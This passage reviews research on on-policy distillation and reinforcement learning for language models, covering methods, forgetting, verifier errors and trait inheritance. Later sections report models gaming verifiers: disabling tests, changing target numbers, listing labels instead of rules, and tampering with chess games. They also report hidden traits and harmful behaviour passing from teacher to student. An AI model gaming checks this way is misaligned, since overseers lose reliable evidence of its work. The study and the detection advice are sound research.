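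Longer reinforcement learning would not have closed the gap, because every run in the experiments that relied on the final answer alone eventually collapsed. But ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave three quarters of the improvement over reinforcement learning alone, so most of the gain didn't depend on the student writing its own text in the first stage.

The teacher didn't have to be very good either. A 7B teacher that scored 30.8% still led to a final score of 42.1%, two points below the result with the 14B teacher.

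### Which preparation works best

A higher score after distillation doesn't always mean a better final model. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways with a 32-billion-parameter teacher, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over eight tests:

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
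| None | 36.5% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions | 37.8% | 47.5% |
| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | 37.0% | 59.2% |

Fine-tuning produced the best model before reinforcement learning but the worst one after it. The starting models probably explain why fine-tuning first helped a lot in the search experiment but not here. Qwen2.5-3B was a base model with little ability to search, while Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training. Fine-tuning mainly made Qwen3-8B's word choices less varied. Its entropy at words typical of reasoning fell from 0.97 to 0.24, while on-policy distillation left it at 1.05. The low entropy after fine-tuning leaves reinforcement learning with little variety in the model's outputs to learn from.

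Pass@k didn't predict the outcome. Given 64 attempts at each problem from the training set, the unprepared model solved 80.4% and the distilled one 80.0%, yet they ended seven points apart, so a developer can't choose a starting point by pass@k alone. This result doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because two models can have the same upper limit and differ in how quickly they approach it. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moved the student towards better lines of reasoning without removing the alternatives, which fits their measurements but remains a hypothesis.

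They also compared the two directions of KL on an 8-billion-parameter model that handles images. Reverse KL scored higher before reinforcement learning (60.7% against 60.2%), but forward KL scored higher afterwards (64.9% against 63.0%). This may be because forward KL tends to cover all of the teacher's likely options, which leaves more of them for reinforcement learning to choose from. Under either KL, students trained on their own text did better than those trained on the teacher's. Forward KL's final lead is under two points, and results may differ on other tasks.

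### Letting the verifier correct the teacher

Using both signals at once would save a stage, and large developers already use distillation alongside reinforcement learning, for example in DeepSeek-V4, according to *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026). But simply adding the two losses together helps little. In the search experiment, it gave the same score as distillation alone. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.1 points or less for two students, and Wang and colleagues found that the combined loss did worse than GRPO alone for two of their three students.

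The likely reason is that the teacher scores every token of every attempt, while the verifier often provides no signal. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, about 65% of the groups had identical rewards, which left nothing to learn from the verifier. Even when the verifier does provide a signal, the teacher's scores may contradict it. Three newer methods therefore use the verifier to decide how much to rely on the teacher.

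Verifiable on-policy distillation (VOPD) checks whether the teacher prefers the attempts that turn out to be correct. Write $S_0$ for a frozen copy of the student from before training. The teacher's preference for attempt $y_i$ is

$$D_i=\ln\frac{T(y_i\mid x)}{S_0(y_i\mid x)}$$

VOPD calculates the correlation $c$ between these preferences and the verifier's rewards within a group. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means perfect disagreement. The loss at each position, with the sums running over the vocabulary, is

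$$\ell=\sum_j S_j\ln\frac{S_j}{T_j}\;-\;\lambda\,c\sum_j S_j\ln\frac{T_j}{S_{0,j}}$$

The first term is ordinary reverse KL. When $c$ is positive, the second term pushes the student further in the direction that leads from the old student to the teacher, and when $c$ is negative, it holds the student back. Together they are equivalent to distilling from an adjusted teacher:

$$T_j^{\text{adjusted}}\;\propto\;T_j^{\,1+\lambda c}\,S_{0,j}^{-\lambda c}$$

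Suppose a group has two correct attempts with teacher preferences of 6 and 2, and two wrong ones with preferences of 4 and 0. The correlation between preference and correctness is 0.45, so the teacher's preferences are a useful but imperfect guide. In the rectangle problem, the teacher gave the multiplication sign a probability of 90% and the student gave it 30%. With $\lambda=0.25$, the value Shi and colleagues used, the adjusted target is about 93%. A correlation of 1 would raise the target to 95%, and a correlation of −1 would lower it to 81%, which is still well above the student's 30%. At this setting, the verifier's results can weaken the teacher's influence on the target but can't reverse its direction.

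The gains are similarly modest. Over eight mathematics tests, VOPD averaged 66.4% with a Qwen3-4B student, compared with 64.7% for ordinary on-policy distillation. With Qwen3-1.7B it averaged 53.3%, compared with 50.9%. More than half of the smaller student's gain doesn't depend on the verifier, since a simpler method that always pushes the student somewhat past the teacher reached 52.3% without using it. VOPD does the same whenever a group's rewards are identical, because it then has no correlation to calculate.

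Reward-aligned distillation (RAD) judges the teacher one token at a time. It works as follows:

1. The student writes attempts, and the teacher scores every token.
2. The software makes a temporary copy of the student and updates it.
3. The copy attempts other problems, and a verifier checks the answers. From these results the software estimates which change in the parameters would raise the reward.
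4. Each of the teacher's token scores gets a weight according to whether following it would move the student in that direction. Weights run from −1 to 1, so the software can ignore the teacher's advice or do the opposite.
5. The software discards the copy and updates the real student with the weighted scores.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of attempts for each. RAD raised the 1.7B student to 39.1%, eight points above ordinary distillation. It raised the 4B student to 59.8%, 6.7 points above distillation and 2.5 above GRPO. RAD also beat GRPO by 6.4 points in programming with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, so the benefit isn't limited to Qwen.

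The weights matter. On four of the competitions, the 1.7B student scored 32.7% with the correct weights, 6.4% when the team shuffled them within each attempt, and 25.0% when no weight could be negative, so reversing the teacher's advice sometimes helped. Because RAD needs extra computation, training the 4B student took 26.8 hours, compared with 14.8 for GRPO. Part of RAD's small lead over GRPO might therefore disappear if both methods had the same training time.

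Distilled RL starts from GRPO instead, and uses the teacher to divide the credit among the tokens of a successful attempt. Each token's weight is the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The software limits extreme ratios and rescales the weights so that their geometric mean over the attempt is 1. Suppose a correct attempt has two tokens and an advantage of +1.73. The first token has a probability of 60% under the teacher and 30% under the student, and the second has 10% under the teacher and 20% under the student. The weights are 2 and 0.5, so the tokens get advantages of 3.46 and 0.87.

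In a failed attempt, every token has a weight of 1, so the update is the same as in ordinary GRPO. Without this rule, the tokens the teacher rates highest would get the heaviest penalties, and the student would learn to avoid them. When Wang and colleagues dropped it, the 4B student's average fell from 59.0% to 50.2%.

The full method beat both GRPO and distillation with all three students, by 1.6 to 3.1 points over the better of the two. The largest gain came with DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, whose teacher was from another family. Distilled RL uses the teacher only to give more credit to the parts of the student's own correct work that the teacher scores highly, so the student doesn't have to match the teacher. When every attempt fails, the advantages are zero and the teacher can't help directly, whereas VOPD and RAD can still use the teacher's scores.

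### Transferring only what reinforcement learning changed

A teacher that is weaker than the student normally makes the student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, to teach DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which started at 56.7%. The student's score fell to about 50%. Yet JustRL had gained more than 20 points from reinforcement learning, so it had clearly learned something useful.

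Their method, Direct-OPD, transfers only the change. It compares the small model after reinforcement learning, $T$, with the same model before it, $T_0$, and gives each token $j$ the score

$$r_j=\ln\frac{T_j}{T_{0,j}}$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for a token that starts a check from 10% to 20%, and the larger student already gives that token 40%. Ordinary distillation would score the token $\ln(0.2/0.4)\approx-0.69$ and discourage it, while Direct-OPD scores it $\ln(0.2/0.1)\approx+0.69$ and encourages it. The student still writes its own attempts, and a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point.

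The reasoning behind this comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The best possible model for that objective satisfies

$$\ln\frac{T(y\mid x)}{T_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\ln Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for all attempts at a problem. The change in an attempt's probability therefore reveals its reward. For JustRL this is only an analogy, because its developers trained it without a KL penalty, and no real run reaches the best possible model. The experiments are what support the method:

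| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (1.5B), through reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, through Direct-OPD | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, through Direct-OPD | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B, through Direct-OPD | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |

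All three students improved, including the two that were already better than JustRL on both tests. A second pair of small models, trained with a different recipe, improved Qwen3-1.7B and the 7B model similarly. The result also bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. A 1.5B model is unlikely to contain mathematical knowledge that a much stronger 4B model lacks, so it probably passed on better ways of working through problems.

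Each transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU hours, not counting the long training of JustRL. For a fairer comparison, Feng and colleagues counted both stages. Reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps took 160 hours on 32 GPUs for a 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. Training the small model and transferring the change therefore took about half as long as training the large one directly, and gave better results for the same number of steps. The saving should grow with the size of the student and the number of students that reuse the same change.

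The scores are reliable only on text the small models can handle. Attempts of 2,000 tokens worked better than attempts of 6,000, which gave the student more room to drift into text that neither small model would be likely to generate. The best strength for the KL penalty varied between pairs of models, so the team adjusted it during training. A developer also needs the small model's parameters from before and after reinforcement learning, which many companies don't publish.

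## What else the student learns: forgetting, shortcuts and inherited traits

Most of the experiments so far measured only the skill their developers wanted to improve, but training also changes the model's other behavior. A student can lose abilities it already had, learn to satisfy a verifier without solving the problem, or pick up habits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on.

### Forgetting

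Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions well. It started from Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, and fine-tuned it on the documents. The model learned about the company, but its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell by almost half:

| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
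| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data was Qwen3-8B's own answers to a public collection of prompts. Mixing in 30% of it prevented most of the damage, but no proportion prevented all the damage. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still forgot.

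Even when the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B only on answers the model had written itself, the model's IFEval score fell, although such text should leave it unchanged on average. The company's explanation is that every batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model a little and the stored answers become off-policy.

To repair the assistant, the company used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher and had it grade the fine-tuned model's answers to chat prompts. This stage used no company documents, yet the score on company questions rose from 36% to 41%, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also answers questions better.

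On-policy distillation could not easily have replaced the documents, though. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested four students on artificial tasks. The students got more than 95% of attempts right when the teacher taught a procedure, but no more than about 30% when the answers depended on facts that only the teacher had learned. A student that hasn't learned a fact spreads its guesses over many candidates and rarely samples the right one.

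### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used fine-tuning in some runs and GRPO, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, in others. They tried dozens of settings and compared models that did equally well on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier scores on six unrelated tests. The fine-tuned models' scores on those tests fell further the better they got at the new task.

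The team's explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model on the new task's prompts $x$, measured by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. Suppose the original model gives a correct answer in form A 30% of the time and in form B 10% of the time, and is wrong 60% of the time. After training, one model uses A 90% of the time and B 4%, while another uses B 90% of the time and A 4%. Both are now right 94% of the time, but the first is at a KL of 1.14 from the original and the second at 1.77. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first result because it reinforces what the model already writes. Fine-tuning leads to whichever form the training text happens to use.

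This number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. To test the link more directly in the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions and fine-tuned on those. The fine-tuned classifier forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. So fine-tuning can preserve old skills if the training text stays close to what the model would have written.

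Later tests support parts of this. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions made it forget more than reinforcement learning did, though KL did not fully predict how much. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether a larger KL comes with more forgetting in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It did on one dataset, but on the other a larger KL often came with less forgetting. Each correlation was based on only six models, so neither result is strong.

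The best-controlled test casts doubt on whether on-policy text itself protects old skills. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student. They separately varied who wrote the text, the direction of KL, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the lower learning rate, scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of who had written the text. With forward KL, accuracy on the new task was almost as high at the lower rate as at the higher one.

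This fits the KL explanation, since larger updates presumably move the model further. It also means a developer whose student is forgetting should try a lower learning rate before switching to on-policy training. Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent all forgetting either. According to *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), models of 3 to 8 billion parameters got worse at some problems of the same kind they were training on, and replaying earlier material reduced this forgetting.

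### When the verifier accepts wrong work

Reinforcement learning can also teach the model mistakes, because GRPO reinforces an attempt that the verifier wrongly accepts exactly as it would a real success.

In mathematics, the usual false positive is a correct answer with faulty reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B during reinforcement learning, using a 32-billion-parameter model to judge its reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of the correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning. If that share stays constant as accuracy rises, more flawed solutions earn full reward. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted such solutions from a trained Qwen3-4B model into six types. In one, the "miracle step", the right result appears without any derivation that leads to it.

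A similar shortcut appears in puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that models trained by RLVR, including Olmo 3 and the much larger GPT-5, often listed the label of each example instead. The list passes a verifier that checks only the examples. Models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, did not do this. But the finished models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that RLVR caused the behavior.

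MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and a stricter version has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of these tasks, using the original tests as the verifier in one set of runs and the stricter tests in the other. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. Of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, 48% were definitely wrong.

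After 400 steps, however, the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters gave similar results. At this scale and length of training, weak tests mostly inflated the model's scores and did little to reduce its actual ability.

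Other verifiers have done far more damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which another model judged the answers. Training collapsed in five out of ten repetitions on a set of mathematics problems, and 88% of the false positives were empty answers. Random verifier mistakes tend to average out, and models tolerate an error rate of up to about 15%. A mistake that the verifier makes every time consistently rewards one kind of wrong answer. It does the most harm when that answer is easy to produce and works on every problem, like an empty answer.

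### Whether a student inherits its teacher's shortcuts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates cheating or only preserves cheating already present in the starting model, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show how a teacher can pass cheating on to the starting model. In their task, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, but it can edit both the problem file and the test file. It can therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or making the test always return "true".

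The team first trained eight models of up to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. This teacher had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The team kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but the cheats passed too and made up 1.2% of the data.

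After this fine-tuning, the students still almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had begun to cheat, and at their peak they did so in 80% to 90% of attempts. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. When the 7B model cheated, it nearly always disabled the test, one of the tricks its teacher had used, whereas the 3B model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the target number. Smaller models were harder to influence, but Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time when cheats made up 5% of a smaller dataset.

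On-policy distillation can also pass on a teacher's faults, but the direction of the KL divergence affects how quickly. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to leave the last item off a list about 20% of the time, a mistake that their students, with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters, initially almost never made. After 42 steps, forward KL had raised the students' rate of this mistake by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

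The reason is the same one that makes it hard for reverse KL to teach tokens the student never samples. Suppose the teacher makes a mistake with probability $q$ and the student with probability $p$. Per unit of learning rate, the student's log-odds of making it, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise on average by

$$\text{forward: } 2(q-p)\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } 2p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

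With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.0007$, the formula gives 0.4 for forward KL and 0.008 for reverse KL. It predicts the order correctly but not the exact speed, because all of a model's tokens share the same parameters.

Reverse KL delays such errors but doesn't block them. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the mistake. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake in 0.11% of their answers picked it up within the original 42 steps. A teacher's scores can also favour answers that are faulty as a whole, which is one cause of the runaway length seen in on-policy distillation, according to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

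### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's cheating is at least visible in its text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can also pass on traits through text that shows no sign of them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. They told the teacher in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
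2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the prompt about the animal.
4. They asked this student about its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and 100 answers to each.

When the teacher favoured wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but a teacher that favoured dolphins had no such effect.

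The theoretical argument concerns a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how outputs respond to changes in the parameters. If training reduces the squared difference with learning rate $\eta$, the first step changes the student by

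$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whatever the prompts are about. This argument holds only for small steps, doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will pick up, and requires both models to have the same $J$. Consistent with that last condition, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

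A shared starting point helps but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models, mostly of 160 million parameters, whose starting parameters and training data they could vary separately. Among students that named the animal more readily than any control student, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It was 0.8 points when both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed.

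The effect can also be fragile. In the wolf experiment, the share fell to 12.9% when the questions came without the standard system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA. But Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full training in a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

More serious traits than a preference for wolves can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model tamper with chess games in order to cheat. A copy trained only on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. A 9-billion-parameter teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts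 and never for prompts with men's names.

### Hidden traits in on-policy training

It might seem safer to let the student write its own text, since it then never reads the teacher's. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with teachers they had fine-tuned to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students were copies of the same models before that fine-tuning, and they trained on harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are the shares of answers that were coherent but harmful:

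| Training of the student | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 28% to 32% |

On-policy distillation was no safer than fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Removing harmful answers from the student's attempts before each update didn't help, because the teacher's scores on the remaining, harmless text still passed on the trait. Training on mathematics problems passed on much less of the trait than training on general prompts, but it still raised the rate of harmful answers several times over.

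A program used as the verifier in reinforcement learning has no obvious way to pass traits to the student, since it only compares numbers, but a language model acting as judge does. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used GRPO to train students of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters to write nonsense words or numbers, scored by a judge model with a preference for one animal. The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by several percent.

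These results create a dilemma for on-policy distillation, because the teachers a student learns from best, such as a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, also pass on hidden traits most strongly.

### Refusals and safety training

Askin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a distilled model's safety depends more on its teacher than on the safety training of its starting model. Safe students became harmful under a harmful teacher, and a safe teacher brought harmful students back almost to their original level of safety. In both cases, though, teacher and student came from the same model.

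The evidence is less clear for DeepSeek's distilled models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the teacher answered many dangerous requests and seemed less safe than DeepSeek-V3. But the students lost little on at least one measure, a Chinese test of recognising risky content. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports an average accuracy on this test of 76.2% for the starting models and 74.0% for the six distilled ones. Further safety training raised this to 83.1%.

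However, training only on the teacher's safe answers is not enough to make a student safe. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), many attacks still worked on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's safe responses. The final answers in those responses were harmless, but the reasoning before them often went back and forth on whether to comply or worked out harmful details, and the students learned from that too.

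Distilled models' refusals can also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some requests to DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, the first sentence of the reasoning determined whether the model would refuse, and openings with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. The distilled Qwen 7B showed the same pattern. These students may have learned to imitate deliberation without it affecting their decisions, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

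### What developers can check before training

The verifier is the easiest part to inspect. Developers can feed it large numbers of wrong answers and see which it accepts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes. In the MBPP experiment, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. It can't reveal tricks that the model learns only later in training.

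The reward curve doesn't show the verifier's mistakes, because a wrongly accepted attempt earns the same reward as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) therefore recommends checking a sample of attempts by a more reliable method during training and using the results to correct the updates.

Developers can also check a teacher's solutions with a stricter test than the one the teacher had to pass. In Countdown-Code, evaluating the arithmetic against the original problem would have exposed every cheat. No such filter works for subliminal traits, so developers have to test the teacher itself, and those tests cover only the traits they thought to look for. The trait the student picks up may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour sometimes raised the student's preference for a similar colour more than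 for the favourite itself.

Some problems appear only later in training or under certain test conditions. The students in Countdown-Code looked honest after distillation and began to cheat only during reinforcement learning. The model that answered in French would have passed any test that didn't include women's names. Li and colleagues found none of the shortened lists when they tested Qwen3 students by always taking the most probable token, but the same students regularly produced them when they sampled their answers, as models normally do in use.
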